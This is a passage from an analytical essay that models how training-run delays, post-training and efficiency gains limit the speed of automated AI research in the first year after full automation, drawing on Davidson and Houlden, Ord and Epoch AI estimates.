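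If the rounds shorten too slowly, infinitely many of them can't finish in a finite time. For example, if the nth round takes 3/n months, the first hundred rounds take about 16 months and the first million about 43, and the total keeps growing without limit.

In the squaring example, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75, although the generation time never changes. The shrinking doubling time that Davidson and Houlden's program tracks therefore doesn't show that progress is heading for infinity, and their simulation stops at the effective limit in any case. Ord's claim that generation times probably have a minimum is more useful for choosing f. If each round at that minimum improves AI by the same proportion, growth becomes a fast exponential and later levels off. On this view, progress could reach a speedup of 8 as rounds get shorter, instead of starting there on the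 first day.

Ord doesn't think this makes automated research safe. A steady tenfold speedup would still bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### How much of f is usable in the first year

Long training runs limit the speedup. Suppose that a new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. Making the research eight times as fast cuts the total from a year to about four months, so new models arrive 2.9 times as often. Even infinitely fast research would make them arrive only four times as often.

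This is too pessimistic, because research continues during training and each new model could include more improvements than the last. A better estimate applies the law of motion but updates the workforce only when a run ends. Assume that runs follow one another without a break, that each uses the algorithms known when it began, and that no gain reaches the workforce any other way. To keep the arithmetic simple, let r be 1, so that without any delay the pace would stay at f. If xₙ is the level of software raised to the power p after n runs, then

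$$x_{n+1} = x_n + c\,x_{n-1}, \qquad c = \frac{p\,T\ln 2}{D}$$

where T is the length of a run and D is the first doubling time. With f at 8, p at 0.3 and 90-day runs, c is 1.64. Starting from 1, x rises to 2.6, 4.3, 8.6 and 15.6 over four runs, which is about 13 software doublings in 360 days. Without the delay, there would be 32. The next table gives the average pace of software progress over those 360 days, relative to the recent pace:

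| f | No delay | 30-day runs | 90-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 32 | 11 | 6.2 |

The training delay removes most of the benefit of a very high f. Raising f from 2 to 32 makes first-year progress 16 times as fast without a delay, but only a little over four times as fast with 90-day runs. When r is 1, making three years of overall progress in one year requires an average speedup of 6. Reaching that average would take an f of about 11 with 30-day runs and about 30 with 90-day runs.

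Companies would have good reason to shorten their training runs. Epoch AI's nine-month limit comes from weighing a longer run against a later start with better technology. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best run length is 1/g, where g is the continuous rate at which efficiency grows. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives a best length of 8.6 months, the same as its median estimate. With hardware fixed and algorithms improving eight times as fast, the best length falls to about six weeks.

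Shorter runs use less compute, so research has to make up the difference before a new model can beat the one already in use. If each halving of the run takes 1.5 software doublings to offset and f is 8, this takes at least about two months from full automation, roughly one of research and then one of training. By then, software in Davidson and Houlden's median simulation has doubled six times. A company that already had a run under way could get a better model sooner, but that model would contain few of the improvements found by the new workforce.

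### Gains that don't wait for a new model

The table assumes that every improvement requires a full training run, but many don't. A company can make an existing model cheaper to run, give it better tools, or train it further. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

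These examples suggest that software can improve a great deal without a new base model, though post-training also takes time and chips. SemiAnalysis attributes OpenAI's gains partly to using much more compute for reinforcement learning. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply a smaller role for such improvements. They adjust the doubling time from eight months to six, which implies that enhancements after pretraining supplied about a quarter of past progress in training efficiency.

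Improvements in running efficiency have the shortest delay, but they may not sustain an explosion alone, because r is probably below 1 when only efficiency gains count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also finds that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, with lower returns than capability in 80% of its simulations.

A loop that improves tools can be even shorter. Ord's estimates range from seconds for redesigning an agent's scaffolding, to months for pretraining, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training with reinforcement learning.

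Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as training would hold back progress. A reasonable guess is that gains from post-training, tools and more efficient inference would keep progress fairly close to its starting pace for the first few months, after which it would depend more on new models. If so, the 30-day column is probably the best guide of the three. With an f of 8, software progress would then average about five times its previous speed over the first year, and overall progress about two and a half times.
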